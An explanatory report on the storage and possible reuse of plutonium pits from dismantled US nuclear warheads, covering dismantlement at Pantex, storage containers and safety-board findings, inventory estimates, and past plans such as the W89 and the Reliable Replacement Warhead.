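# Storage and reuse of plutonium pits from dismantled US nuclear warheads

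## What a pit is and what dismantling a warhead leaves behind

A plutonium pit is the metal core of a nuclear warhead's first stage, a hollow shell that explosives compress to start the nuclear explosion. The United States last made pits in large numbers in 1989, at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado. It dismantles warheads at the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas, and usually stores the pits there intact. Thousands have accumulated. The government keeps some in reserve for future weapons and some for possible use in refurbished warheads, and it has declared others surplus.

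Dismantlement reduces the number of warheads but leaves intact the pit, the part that the United States has found hardest to make. How much capability the country gives up depends on what happens to the other parts, how hard they are to replace, and how easily a pit can go back into a weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, builds, maintains and dismantles the warheads.

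### Inside a warhead

*Nuclear Weapons* (2014) describes in detail the parts of a nuclear weapon and how NNSA takes them apart. It is the unclassified summary of a secret review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Every weapon in the US stockpile has two stages, a primary and a secondary. The primary consists of the pit and the high explosives around it. The secondary sits in a sealed container, the canned subassembly, which can hold highly enriched uranium and other materials. The primary explodes first and sets off the secondary. The batteries, radars, arming and firing systems and, on some bombs, a parachute are outside these two stages. The pit is about the size of a bowling ball, according to NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

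A warhead also carries a reservoir of two forms of hydrogen gas, deuterium and tritium, which flow into the hollow pit when the weapon goes off. There they fuse and release neutrons that split more of the plutonium, a process called boosting. The physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel write in their foreword to Spaulding's *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that a modern primary gets most of its energy this way. They also note that tritium has a half-life of 12 years. It has to be replenished periodically, because only a quarter would remain after 24 years.

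Arguments about old pits constantly refer to a primary's margin, which is the amount by which the energy it is expected to release exceeds the minimum needed to set off the secondary. The National Academies explained the idea with a detonator in a study of how the weapons laboratories assess warheads. If the detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150, give or take 10, the margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15. The ratio is about 3.3, so an engineer can trust the detonator without knowing either voltage exactly. The laboratories make the same kind of comparison for the energy of a primary, but those uncertainties do not simply add up, and the numbers come from complicated computer models.

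Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, the laboratories have had to estimate warheads' margins from old test records, simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear yield. According to the National Academies, NNSA has expressed concern that many small changes over the years could move a warhead away from the design that was tested. Using a pit from another warhead is a larger change than most of those, and the laboratories can't check the result with a nuclear test.

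### One warhead, from the stockpile to the storage magazine

A warhead is first retired, which NNSA (2006) described as "paperwork to remove warhead from active or inactive status". All its parts are still there, in working order or close to it. Some retired warheads go into "managed retirement", in which, GAO explains, NNSA maintains them so that the military could reactivate them if a type in the stockpile failed catastrophically. A joint committee of the defence and energy departments has to approve their dismantlement. NNSA sometimes returns a warhead already released for dismantlement to the stockpile to replace one that inspectors have taken apart. The rest wait to be dismantled, often for years.

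NNSA then drives the warhead to Pantex in a specially built vehicle and puts it in a storage magazine. Before technicians may open a type of warhead, the laboratories and the plant must work out the hazards, provide the tools and train the crew. Technicians who have not worked on a type for a year lose their certification for it. In 2014, Pantex had 37 bays and 10 cells, which are more heavily protected, for dismantling warheads. It uses the same rooms to inspect and refurbish warheads that stay in the stockpile. Pantex also assembles warheads, so it keeps up the skills that any later attempt to rebuild an arsenal would need.

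In a bay, the crew removes the electronics and other outer parts and lifts out the package that contains the two stages. If the primary contains the more sensitive, conventional type of high explosive, the crew moves this package to a cell. There the crew separates the explosive from the pit, and NNSA then counts the warhead as dismantled. NNSA's definition does not require destroying the pit or doing anything else to it.

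What happens next differs a good deal from part to part.

Pantex burns the high explosive in the open air. The explosive is among the easier components to replace. *About Pantex*, a fact sheet from Consolidated Nuclear Security, which then ran the plant, lists making high explosives among the plant's jobs. NNSA also plans to buy explosive material for four warhead programmes, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress.

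The pit goes into a container and back to the storage area, where it may stay for decades. It survives whole.

The canned subassembly goes to the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. If NNSA has no further use for it, workers there take it apart and recover the highly enriched uranium, which can fuel Navy ship reactors or go into other weapons. But NNSA keeps many subassemblies whole. At the time of GAO's review, NNSA was holding two types as options for a refurbished missile warhead and four more for a planned cruise missile. It was also keeping another type, which the laboratories called an "irreplaceable national asset", while the government considered whether it might be useful against an asteroid on course for Earth.

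The reason for this caution is that the United States no longer produces highly enriched uranium for weapons and must rely on its existing stock. Still, Y-12 has gone on making canned subassemblies. In September 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that the plant had completed the ones it needed for the B61-13, a new version of an old bomb, seven months early. The capability has had gaps. According to NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026), the country has only now regained the ability to produce a specialised material used in its weapons. Secondaries therefore seem hard to replace, but production at Y-12 never stopped completely, as pit production did.

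Tritium is sent to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, still in its reservoirs, according to NNSA's *Dismantlement Fact Sheet* (2013). It decays so fast that saving it is worthwhile only up to a point. An arsenal needs a steady supply whether or not anyone is dismantling warheads, and the Department of Energy is asking for more money to extract new tritium and recycle the old.

The thousands of smaller parts that remain are electrical and mechanical components, which go to a plant in Kansas City or a warehouse at Pantex. Workers crush or shred some of them, and bury some of the secret or contaminated ones in Nevada. GAO counted about 3.35 million non-nuclear components in storage at Pantex in May 2013, of which NNSA planned to keep about 3 million for possible reuse. Contractors estimated that 1.4 million of these were ordinary hardware such as screws, nuts and bolts. The stored components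 also included more than 6,000 parts of the B43 bomb, which left the stockpile in 1991. The laboratories asked to keep 650 small rocket motors, but decided they could manage with 50 after Pantex questioned the request.

Officials had learned from an expensive mistake. NNSA had once buried the central cases of dismantled B61 bombs in Nevada, then found that it needed them to refurbish other B61s. It dug them up because making new ones would have cost more. Officials told GAO that some non-nuclear parts are impossible to make again. A country that wanted to rebuild warheads from stored pits would therefore have to check that it still had, or could still make, the other parts.

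### Why the pit matters most

The pit differs from other warhead parts because for a long time there was no factory for it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008) reports that the energy department lost its ability to manufacture pits in 1989, when Rocky Flats closed. During the Cold War that plant could make more than 1,000 a year, according to NNSA. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which had made the first pits in 1945, went on making a few for research, but up to 2021 it supplied the stockpile only with replacements for 31 warheads, between 2007 and 2011, fewer than Rocky Flats could make in two weeks at full capacity. The figure of 31 comes from the laboratory's *Pit production explained* (2021).

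The United States lacked the plant and the trained people to purify, cast, weld and inspect plutonium to the standard that a warhead requires. It had also stopped producing plutonium for weapons, but it still has a great deal of the metal, much of it in old pits. One Los Alamos manager said that the laboratory hoped to make in a year what Rocky Flats could have made in a week. The official goal is 80 pits a year from two sites, and in its request for fiscal 2027 the Department of Energy still aims to reach it "as close to 2030 as possible".

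For more than three decades, then, the United States made almost no new pits. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said in 2021 that "if we don't have pits, we don't have nuclear weapons". But a pit in a container is not a weapon, because it has no explosives, tritium or secondary. It may not last indefinitely either, though Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, regard ageing as a poor reason to hurry to make new ones.

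### Retired, dismantled, surplus, unusable

Retiring a warhead, dismantling it, declaring its plutonium surplus, and making that plutonium unusable in weapons are separate steps that news reports often conflate. They can happen decades apart, and taking one does not commit a government to the next.

NNSA's *Nuclear Weapons Life Cycle* (2022) divides the last phase of a warhead's life into retirement (7A), dismantlement (7B) and the disposal of components and material (7C). Retirement removes the warhead from the stockpile count, so the published size of the arsenal falls while the warhead is still in one piece. Dismantlement removes the explosive from the pit. Phase 7C covers pits with different futures, because a pit in a storage magazine may be waiting for disposal or for a new warhead, and it looks the same in both cases.

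In 1994 the United States declared 38.2 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium surplus to its national security needs, much of it in pits. Twenty years later GAO found that NNSA had no dedicated means of taking the surplus pits apart, and that they were accumulating at Pantex alongside the pits the government meant to keep. The declaration had changed only what officials intended to do with the plutonium, and a later government could in principle reverse it.

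Making plutonium unusable for weapons requires a physical change that would be slow or expensive to undo. Breaking up a pit is not enough, since the metal can be cast again. Converting the metal to oxide powder, the planned first step in turning surplus pits into reactor fuel, is not enough either. Los Alamos, as part of its work on new pits, purifies plutonium into an oxide that it can store or convert back to metal. To meet that standard, the fuel would have had to go through a reactor. The United States has still not settled what to do with its surplus plutonium. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reported a proposal to give such plutonium to reactor companies, at a time when the country had no mixed-oxide reactors that could use it as fuel.

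NNSA has itself blurred these stages in public. In a 2013 fact sheet, it promised that all weapons retired by 2009 would be "permanently eliminated by 2022" and that their pits would be disassembled and eliminated too. A year later, GAO reported that there was no established way to disassemble and eliminate the pits. NNSA was also returning some of the retired weapons to the stockpile and counting them towards the goal, on the grounds that each replaced another warhead that had been taken apart for inspection. NNSA objected when GAO called this potentially misleading. The one-for-one replacement makes its count defensible, but a reader of the fact sheet would probably not have guessed that a "permanently eliminated" warhead might be back in service.

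The stated purpose of dismantlement has also changed. Officials told GAO that it showed the country's commitment to disarmament. The Department of Energy now tells Congress that the dismantlement programme will "recover critical components and materials" for existing weapons, naval reactors and other national priorities. Dismantling a single warhead can serve both purposes, which is partly why it is hard to judge what dismantlement achieves.

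### Reuse and recycling

A stored pit can contribute to a new warhead by two routes, and they make very different demands. In pit reuse, the pit goes whole, or with slight modification, into a warhead other than the one it came from. The plutonium needs no melting or casting. What the laboratories have to establish is that this pit, with the explosives and the secondary of its new home, will perform with enough margin, and they have to do so without a nuclear test. (A warhead that gets its own pit back after refurbishment is a simpler case, and does not count as reuse in this sense.)

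Pit recycling uses old pits as raw material for new ones. In the process Los Alamos describes, Pantex ships the old pit to New Mexico, where workers take it apart and use high-temperature chemistry to remove the impurities that decades of radioactive decay have left in the plutonium. They recover what plutonium they can from the residues, cast the purified metal in a mould, test samples, and weld the cast pieces into a new pit. After a last inspection, the new pit receives a diamond-shaped stamp and goes back to Pantex for assembly. The plutonium in one new pit comes from several old ones.

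NNSA intends to combine reused pits with new ones, so both reuse and recycling remain options. The difference between them matters a great deal when pits are needed quickly. Reuse is limited by the number of suitable pits in storage and avoids pit manufacturing, which the United States has struggled to restore. Recycling requires manufacturing, so however many old pits are at Pantex, it can yield new ones no faster than the production plants can make them.

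## How thousands of pits came to be stored at Pantex, 1989 to today

Nobody planned to keep thousands of pits at Pantex. During the Cold War, Rocky Flats in Colorado made pits and sent them to Pantex in Texas, where technicians built them into warheads. When the military gave up a warhead, Pantex took it apart and normally kept the pit only until it could be shipped back to Rocky Flats, which recovered the plutonium and made new pits from it. Recovering plutonium and making pits were two of Rocky Flats' primary missions, according to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision* (1997) on the future of Pantex.

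### The end of the Rocky Flats cycle

In December 1989 the department stopped plutonium work at Rocky Flats while it dealt with safety and environmental problems. Shipments of old pits from Pantex stopped too. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Why Expanded Plutonium Pit Production is Wrong* (2026), a briefing by a Californian campaign group, attributes the shutdown to an FBI raid on the plant earlier that year. Garwin and von Hippel, in their foreword to Spaulding's report, blame the plant's releases of plutonium oxide, a powerful carcinogen, from fires and from waste stored outdoors. These explanations are compatible, because the FBI agents were looking for environmental crimes. Garwin and von Hippel also suspect that the government delayed closing the plant until the arms race ended and its products were no longer needed.

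At first the department treated the stoppage as temporary. Pantex went on dismantling warheads and put the pits in Zone 4, the part of the plant with the storage magazines, planning to keep them there until Rocky Flats could take them again. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ballistic missiles. Cuts like these sent more old warheads to Pantex and left the country with little need for new weapons or new pits, so in January 1992 the department gave up trying to restart plutonium processing at Rocky Flats.

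After the energy department decided not to reopen Rocky Flats, it also moved many of the plant's pits to Pantex, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board recounted in a review of pit storage (DNFSB, 2022). The board is a federal body that advises the department on safety at its weapons plants but cannot give it orders.

### From 12,000 pits to 20,000

By early 1994 the Department of Energy needed formal permission to store pits at Pantex, which it was already doing. It assessed the environmental effects of storing up to 20,000 pits there and found nothing significant. The department called this storage interim, to last until the government had decided where to keep the plutonium it wanted for national security and how to dispose of the surplus. After comments from the State of Texas and local officials, however, it promised to store no more than 12,000 pits until it had completed an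 environmental impact statement for the whole site.

That statement appeared in November 1996. One option was to leave the limit at 12,000 pits. The pits had nowhere else to go, so Pantex would then have to stop dismantling warheads when it reached the limit, as the Department of Energy acknowledged.

The department also considered moving either 8,000 or all 20,000 pits to another site. The candidates were the Nevada Test Site, the Savannah River Site, Hanford in Washington State, and an air force base in New Mexico with an old weapons storage area. It found only small environmental differences between the options. One of the larger differences was in the total radiation dose to workers, measured in person-rem. Keeping 20,000 pits at Pantex instead of 12,000 would add 17 person-rem. Moving them all would add as much as 283 person-rem, because workers would have to handle each pit again to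 load it onto a truck.

The options differed little in their risk to the public. The accident that posed the greatest radiation risk to the public was an aircraft crash that set off the conventional explosives in complete weapons, and there would be weapons at Pantex wherever the pits went. The department estimated that this risk amounted to 0.0000072 extra cancer deaths a year among people living within 50 miles, or roughly one death in 140,000 years.

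In January 1997 the department chose to keep the pits at Pantex and raised the limit to 20,000. In the same decision, it approved a facility to prepare old pits for reuse.

The analysis behind the new limit covered about ten years, to 2006. The government had not decided what to do with the pits by then, and the Department of Energy (2018) still cited the 1997 decision and its limit of 20,000. Officials still speak of "staging" pits at Pantex, a word that made more sense when they expected to ship the pits to Colorado within a few months.

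### Estimates of the number in storage

The government keeps its exact count of the pits at Pantex secret. In early 2020, Pantex gave staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) a classified spreadsheet listing every pit at the plant. The board published only percentages drawn from it, so outsiders have to estimate the total from scattered evidence.

The number must have been below 12,000 in late 1996, when the department was still discussing what would happen if it reached that limit. It had apparently passed 12,000 by early 2001. Moniak (2001), in *Plutonium*, a report for the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, wrote of "more than 12,000 plutonium pits" in the department's care. Moniak's inventory table lists a national total of 20,000 pits, containing 66.1 metric tons of plutonium. This total is easily confused with the 20,000-pit limit at Pantex.

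Published estimates of the current number of stored pits differ by at least a quarter. Some accounts from 2026 still put about 12,000 at Pantex. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Agency Releases Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) gives more than 15,000 in reserve, where "reserve" seems to mean all pits in storage.

The higher estimate seems more plausible. The figure of 12,000 matches both the 1994 limit and Moniak's 2001 number, so it may be old. DNFSB found that the stock at Pantex grew by 10 percent between 2014 and 2021. If Pantex held 12,000 pits in 2001 and still holds 12,000, then at some point more pits must have left than arrived, which is unlikely given the lack of a working disposal route. The growth rate can't confirm the higher figure, because it fits any starting number. For example, a stock of 15,000 in 2021 would imply about 13,600 in 2014.

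Outsiders know even less about the strategic reserve, the stored pits that the government keeps for possible use in weapons. A common estimate is 4,000 to 5,000 pits, but its origin is unclear and it deserves little confidence. If it is right, the reserve is about a quarter to two-fifths of the pits at Pantex. The rest would be surplus or waiting to go back into refurbished warheads.

The government has also changed which pits belong in which group. The Department of Energy's *Analysis of Stockpile Management Alternatives* (1996) assumed that the reserve would stay at the plant that assembles warheads and treated excess material separately. According to Moniak, the department reclassified an undisclosed number of surplus pits as "national security assets" two years later. Moniak adds that the weapons laboratories then went nearly two years without giving Pantex a list of these pits, despite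 repeated requests. Moniak was a campaigner and a harsh critic of the department, but the complaint is specific. If it is correct, the people storing the pits did not know for certain which ones the government wanted to keep. Because pits can be reclassified, even an accurate figure for the reserve would hold only for a particular year.

### How Pantex stores a pit

Plutonium metal corrodes in air, and the corrosion can produce material that spreads easily and is dangerous to inhale. Manufacturers therefore normally clad the plutonium in a pit in corrosion-resistant metal. Inside a warhead, the weapon's sealed atmosphere also protects the pit. After dismantlement, the pit depends on its cladding and the container the plant puts it in.

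For years the usual container was a drum called the AL-R8. Inside, the pit is packed in Celotex, a fibreboard made from sugar cane, paper, starch and wax. The Celotex insulates and cushions the pit and keeps it centred, but it can also hold considerable moisture and chlorides, which promote corrosion. Radioactive decay warms the pit slightly, and the heat and radiation gradually break down the fibreboard, releasing more substances that can corrode metal. The drum has a one-inch vent hole, so air gets in, and plutonium could get out if the cladding failed.

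The laboratories that designed the pits warned about this in letters to the department and Pantex in 1995 and 1997. They recommended that no pit spend an appreciable time in these drums.

The improved version has a sealed insert, a leak-tight vessel that fits inside the drum. The vessel holds the pit in an inert gas, and the fibreboard stays outside. If a pit broke, the vessel would contain any plutonium that escaped. It also reduces the radiation dose to the people handling it and can add protection against an accidental chain reaction. Pantex tells the containers apart by colour. Drums without an insert are black, and the most common drums with one are white.

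The Zone 4 magazines have no climate control, and when the safety board studied them in the 1990s, their ordinary ventilation let in outside air. Zone 12 South has vaults and converted bays with controlled temperatures. Workers can arrange the containers so that each pit is easy to reach for inspection, repackaging or reuse. They can also store them more densely for longer periods, using a special forklift to stack racks of drums turned on their sides. Dense storage would slightly slow the country's ability to put pits back into weapons, because workers would need longer to retrieve them.

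### The first repackaging campaign

The department's first solution was a welded container called the AT-400A. It planned to repackage 12,000 pits in these containers and spent $50 million developing them, according to Moniak, but cancelled the effort in 1997 after filling only 20. DNFSB puts the number at 18 and attributes the cancellation to cost and the time workers needed to weld the containers shut and reopen them. Workers later moved the pits from the AT-400A containers into sealed inserts, which close with bolts. Late in 1997 the department also dropped a plan to upgrade a Pantex building for storing surplus pits.

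By then the safety board had realised that the pits would stay at Pantex. It published a technical report on the dangers in November 1997 and formally recommended improving their storage in August 1999. In January 2000 the department promised to repackage every pit at Pantex in a container with a sealed insert.

Repackaging started slowly. In February 2001 Moniak complained that the department was not providing the money to repackage the 200 pits a month it had promised. At 200 a month, 12,000 pits would take five years, and the department finished most of the work in roughly that time. In 2005 it told the board that it had repackaged almost all of the pits, and the board closed its recommendation.

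### How pits ended up back in unsealed drums

Pantex continued to dismantle warheads after 2005, and each pit without an immediate use needed a new sealed container. In 2006 the laboratories changed their storage rules so that no pit could stay in an unsealed drum for more than 24 consecutive months without their approval. They removed this limit in 2014.

The safety board's staff compared the 2014 and 2021 inventories and found that the share of pits in unsealed drums had risen from 8 percent to 14 percent. The total number of pits had also grown, so the number in unsealed drums had nearly doubled. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in the whole stock. If Pantex had between 12,000 and 15,000 pits in 2021, about 1,700 to 2,100 of them were in unsealed drums.

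Some of these pits were in unsealed drums only temporarily, for example on their way to an inspection or a refurbished warhead. The staff did not think this could explain 14 percent of the inventory, since many were types that no current refurbishment programme used and others had been in unsealed drums since at least 2014. All of them were in the climate-controlled buildings of Zone 12 South, and every pit in the Zone 4 magazines had a sealed insert, so no pit was in an unsealed drum in an uncontrolled building, the worst combination of the 1990s.

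DNFSB nevertheless worried about the pace of repackaging. The contractor, Consolidated Nuclear Security, said it was achieving only about a tenth of its annual goals because the work lacked money and priority. It also argued that the department's old promise covered only the magazines in Zone 4. DNFSB's staff disagreed, and the department's plan supports them, since it referred to "all pits stored at the Pantex Plant".

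The board's staff found a similar gap in the plant's safety documents. According to the documents, Pantex kept certain older, higher-risk pits only in sealed inserts, but several of these pits were in drums without a sealed insert. The contractor replied that it could delete the statement because it was not a formal safety requirement.

In 2017 Pantex workers found rust on the outer drums of some containers with sealed inserts. They moved the pits back into older, unsealed drums while engineers investigated, and the pits were still there when the board's staff did their review. The contractor said it would repackage them "as time and resources allow".

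Hruby (2022), then the head of NNSA, replied to the board that June. She wrote that the pits were safe in either kind of container and that regular sampling and inspection had found no problems. NNSA still thought it prudent to move the pits into sealed inserts. The report enclosed with her letter attributed the delay to fire protection repairs that closed packaging bays in 2013, the rust that halted work in 2018 and 2019, and managers' decision to move packaging staff to weapons production during the pandemic.

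NNSA also explained why the laboratories had dropped the 24-month limit. The limit had never had a clear quantitative basis, and the plant had struggled to meet it from the start. Workers had since become better at cleaning the surfaces of pits, and all the unsealed drums were now in temperature-controlled rooms. These points are reasonable, but none of them is a calculation showing that longer storage is safe. NNSA conceded that the laboratories had not worked out how the chance of damage grows with time in an unsealed drum. The laboratories did not intend to set a new limit.

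The reassurance therefore rests on inspections that have found nothing wrong so far. Those results are some evidence that the pits are sound, particularly since the board accepts that cladding has rarely failed. NNSA and the board also agree about what damages pits and which container is better. They disagreed mostly about urgency, and Pantex gave priority to weapons production.

The containers also affect how useful the pits are. NNSA wrote that sealed inserts give the best assurance of a pit's "pedigree", meaning that the laboratories can trust its history. A pit that has spent ten years next to damp fibreboard may be safe to store, but the laboratories would presumably want to examine it more closely before putting it into a warhead they could not test.

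### The backlog and the new rules, 2022 to 2026

Hruby's letter set a target for growth in the number of pits in unsealed drums to start slowing in fiscal 2024, and for Pantex to repackage all such pits in its inventory with no near-term use by the end of fiscal 2026. Pits due to go into weapons or be inspected would stay as they were. The plan depended on money, extra staff and two bays set aside for the work.

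The deadline passed at the end of September 2026, and public documents do not show whether Pantex met it. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) reviews the plant's new operator, PanTeXas Deterrence, over the eleven months to September 2025 and credits it with finishing "pit repackaging efforts ahead of schedule". That is encouraging after the years in which Pantex managed a tenth of its goal. But NNSA gives no number of pits, and the schedule could have been for one year's quota or for the whole backlog. A new percentage from the safety board, comparable with the 8 and 14 percent, would show whether Pantex met the deadline.

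Meanwhile NNSA has loosened the safety rules for storage. Federal regulations normally require a nuclear facility to have a documented safety analysis, a formal account of what could go wrong and which controls prevent it. In March 2026 NNSA exempted all the existing buildings in one secure area of Pantex from this requirement, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026). Pantex uses the area to store and move nuclear weapons and nuclear material. The board's inspectors do not name the area, but their description fits Zone 4. If it is Zone 4, the exemption covers the magazines that hold pits.

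It took effect immediately. Managers told the inspectors that most existing practices would continue until the company had worked out replacements, and a separate standard still requires the company to analyse explosive hazards. But the company will no longer report breaches of the old safety requirements in these buildings. In DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 15, 2026* (2026), the inspectors asked how the company would now check that a change to a building or procedure had not created a new hazard.

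That month, in a small example of the problem, a light fixture came loose and fell from the top of a tall lighting tower in the exempted area. The company recorded the event and closed the case, then reopened it after NNSA's local office questioned its reasoning. The tower was too far from the buildings and transport routes to have needed analysis even under the old rules, so the exemption did not cause the lapse. But the exemption left the office with fewer formal requirements to support its question.

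The buildings seem to be in fair condition. An inspector who accompanied the company's engineers to a few of them in April saw limited cracking in the concrete and no apparent water intrusion, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 10, 2026* (2026). The board was still trying to find out whether the company would have to continue such inspections under the exemption. A further request would end the requirement to review natural hazards at Pantex every ten years and whenever significant new data appear, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 20, 2026* (2026). These reviews matter more for buildings that have held pits much longer than the ten years for which the department originally assessed them.

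In the longer term, NNSA plans to build a new storage facility. *Plans for New Pantex Pit Storage Facility Moving Forward Again* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that NNSA's local office had just requested the first formal approval to replace an ageing storage bunker. In July 2026, NNSA's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) gave the project environmental clearance. The new facility would be underground, south of the production area, with a corkscrew ramp leading down from a loading building and a connection to the plant's existing ramps. NNSA would move weapons and components there from their present storage. It has exempted this facility, too, from the safety-analysis rules.

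NNSA justifies the project partly by a shortage of space, since it expects to need more than the present capacity "soon". This suggests that it expects to store pits at Pantex for decades more. The space also has to hold complete weapons and other components, so it could run short long before Pantex reaches the limit of 20,000 pits set in 1997.

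## Plans to put old pits into other warheads, 1989 to 2017

After Rocky Flats stopped making pits, new warheads had to use existing ones. Over the next three decades the government planned several such warheads, but none entered service. A president cancelled one missile, Congress withheld money for other projects, and the last plan had little support in the Navy. None of these plans seems to have failed because of the condition of the stored pits.

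### The W89 and the pits of the W68

The United States numbers its warhead designs, using the prefix W for missile warheads and B for bombs. The W89 was the warhead for SRAM II, a short-range missile for bombers. It was meant to replace the W69, which could burn or detonate in an aircraft fire and spread plutonium over a wide area. The Department of Energy told senators this in written answers in May 1991, published in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Weapons Research and Development* (1991). The Pentagon had already taken the missile that carried the W69 off alert, and the department called the W89 the long-term solution. It planned to build W89s from 1994 to 1998, starting a year later than first intended. It blamed the delay on SRAM II's motor and reported no technical problems with the warhead.

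However, the warhead needed pits, and Rocky Flats was shut. The plant had not finished making pits for the W88, the newest warhead for the Trident II submarine missile, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production Options for Congress* (Medalia 2014). The senators asked how the closure could affect the W89. The department's published answer explains why replacing the W69 made more sense than modifying it, but the rest is deleted.

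Pit reuse was publicly known by then. In August 1991, *Bomb Plant Restart A Misguided Move*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, opposed reopening Rocky Flats partly because a technique for putting retired pits into new weapons was in development. That December, in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1991) told three senators that the W89 could use salvaged pits if Rocky Flats stayed closed. Ray Kidder had been a physicist for 35 years at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design US warheads.

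Spaulding identifies the warhead that would supply the pits, which Kidder did not name, as the W68, which the Navy's Poseidon missiles had carried. The United States built 5,250 W68s. The W68 was an old design without modern safety features, so the laboratory could not reuse its pit unchanged. According to Spaulding, the designers clad the pit in vanadium, a metal with a high melting point, to make it fire-resistant.

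Kidder defines a fire-resistant pit as one with a metal shell that can withstand prolonged exposure to burning jet fuel, at about 1,000°C. The shell must contain the plutonium even if it melts, although molten plutonium corrodes metal. This helps only if the high explosive does not detonate. A detonation turns most of the plutonium into fine particles and typically contaminates an area about 100 times larger than a fire alone. The W89 therefore also used insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely than conventional explosive to detonate in a fire or a crash. The old pit would have had a new outer layer and a different explosive around it.

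The laboratory apparently tried the combination in a nuclear test. Kidder reports, in a footnote that seems to refer to the W89, that one performance test with a salvaged pit had already succeeded. Spaulding writes more cautiously that the new configuration "is believed" to have been proven in a full-scale underground test.

The evidence for the W89 is stronger for some details than for others. The Department of Energy's answers establish the insensitive explosive, the fire-resistant pit and the production schedule. Kidder is the source for the use of salvaged pits and the successful test. He worked at a weapons laboratory but spoke only for himself. Spaulding, writing more than 30 years later, is the source for the W68 as donor, the figure of 5,250 and the vanadium. These details fit the older record, since Kidder lists the W68 among the warheads that the military had retired or was retiring,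 but the 1991 documents do not confirm them.

On 28 September 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled SRAM II as part of President Bush's arms cuts. Kidder expected work on the W89 to continue, because it might replace the W88 on Trident II. Safety was an argument for replacing the W88. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, warned that an accident with a Trident missile could scatter plutonium over a populated area, and estimated that improving the missiles and warheads would take several billion dollars and a few nuclear tests. But the Navy did not want insensitive explosive, which is heavier and would have shortened the missile's range. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and ended the W89 programme soon afterwards.

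The end of nuclear testing in 1992 mattered so much for reuse because warheads with salvaged pits were expected to need more tests than those with new pits. Kidder, an experienced weapons physicist, estimated how many tests it would take to build various warheads with each kind of pit. For every existing design on the list, using salvaged pits added one test. Replacing the W88 with the W89 would take three tests instead of two. The W88 itself could probably not take a salvaged pit without changes that amounted to "an essentially new design".

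Spaulding argues that the W68 pits presumably remain available and have been shown to work with insensitive explosive, but this probably overstates how many are ready for reuse. Rocky Flats was still recovering plutonium from old pits until 1989, so it may have processed some of the 5,250 before the W89 needed them. The government may also have declared others surplus. The test is good evidence that the laboratories could convert a W68 pit, but W89 production never began, so most of the pits that remain in Texas presumably still lack the fire-resistant cladding.

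### The earth penetrator

In the early 2000s the laboratories studied the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a bomb meant to destroy deep bunkers by burying itself in the ground before exploding. It would have been an existing bomb, the B61 or the B83, in a stronger case. The converted bomb would have kept its own pit, so the project need not have taken any from storage. Spaulding includes it among the proposals that would have relied on pit reuse, though it fits that description only loosely.

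The United States had done something similar in the 1990s, when it modified the B61-7 bomb to make the earth-penetrating B61-11, according to Cochran and McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The new project met strong opposition in Congress, which cut its funding, and the administration dropped its request for more money in 2005.

### The second Reliable Replacement Warhead

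The Reliable Replacement Warhead programme, which Congress started in 2004, was a more serious attempt at reuse. Cold War designers had tried to get the most explosive power from the least weight, which left some warheads with little margin. The programme would accept heavier warheads in return for more margin and better safety. In 2007 Livermore won the competition to design the first warhead, which would have had a newly designed pit. Livermore's proposal was based on a warhead it had tested in the 1980s, and press reports linked the design to the W89.

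The second warhead, RRW-2, was for bombs and cruise missiles and had to use existing pits. It never got beyond a concept study. Congress refused to fund the programme in its 2008 budget, both studies stopped, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009.

Congress also told NNSA to assess whether old pits would be adequate. NNSA responded in 2008 with its *Report on the Feasibility of Using Existing Pits*, an unusually full public account of the official view. NNSA compared three options. Putting an old pit into the warhead unchanged was possible but offered only limited improvements in margin and safety. Modifying the pit would allow greater improvements but require new investment in manufacturing. A new pit would give the designers the most freedom.

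NNSA considered bombs the best candidates for pit reuse because they have plenty of room and can carry extra weight. Reusing pits in missile warheads was much more challenging. NNSA included reuse in bombs among its planning options, but did not count on reuse in missile warheads when it estimated how many new pits it would need.

It gave no public number for the pits that RRW-2 might have used. Almost all the pits for some warhead types were already in the stockpile, while other types had large numbers in retired warheads or in storage. The older pits were generally less desirable, and the laboratories had not assessed how long most of them would last. The newer ones were scarce or already committed. Far fewer pits were therefore suitable and available for any particular warhead than the thousands held at Pantex.

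NNSA was not neutral, because it wanted the replacement programme and a plant that could make 50 to 80 pits a year. Since the studies had stopped, its conclusions rested on the judgement of laboratory designers, who also favoured new pits. These preferences make its concessions about reuse somewhat more credible. NNSA accepted that reuse was feasible for bombs and possible for missiles, and that it would have to plan on using old pits until it could make enough new ones.

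### Getting a stored pit accepted

Before a pit that has spent years in a container can go into a warhead, technicians have to establish that it still meets its specification. This includes checking its records, cleaning and examining its surface, measuring and weighing it, and looking for leaks and hidden flaws. They aim to restore it to "war reserve" quality, the standard for any part that goes into the stockpile.

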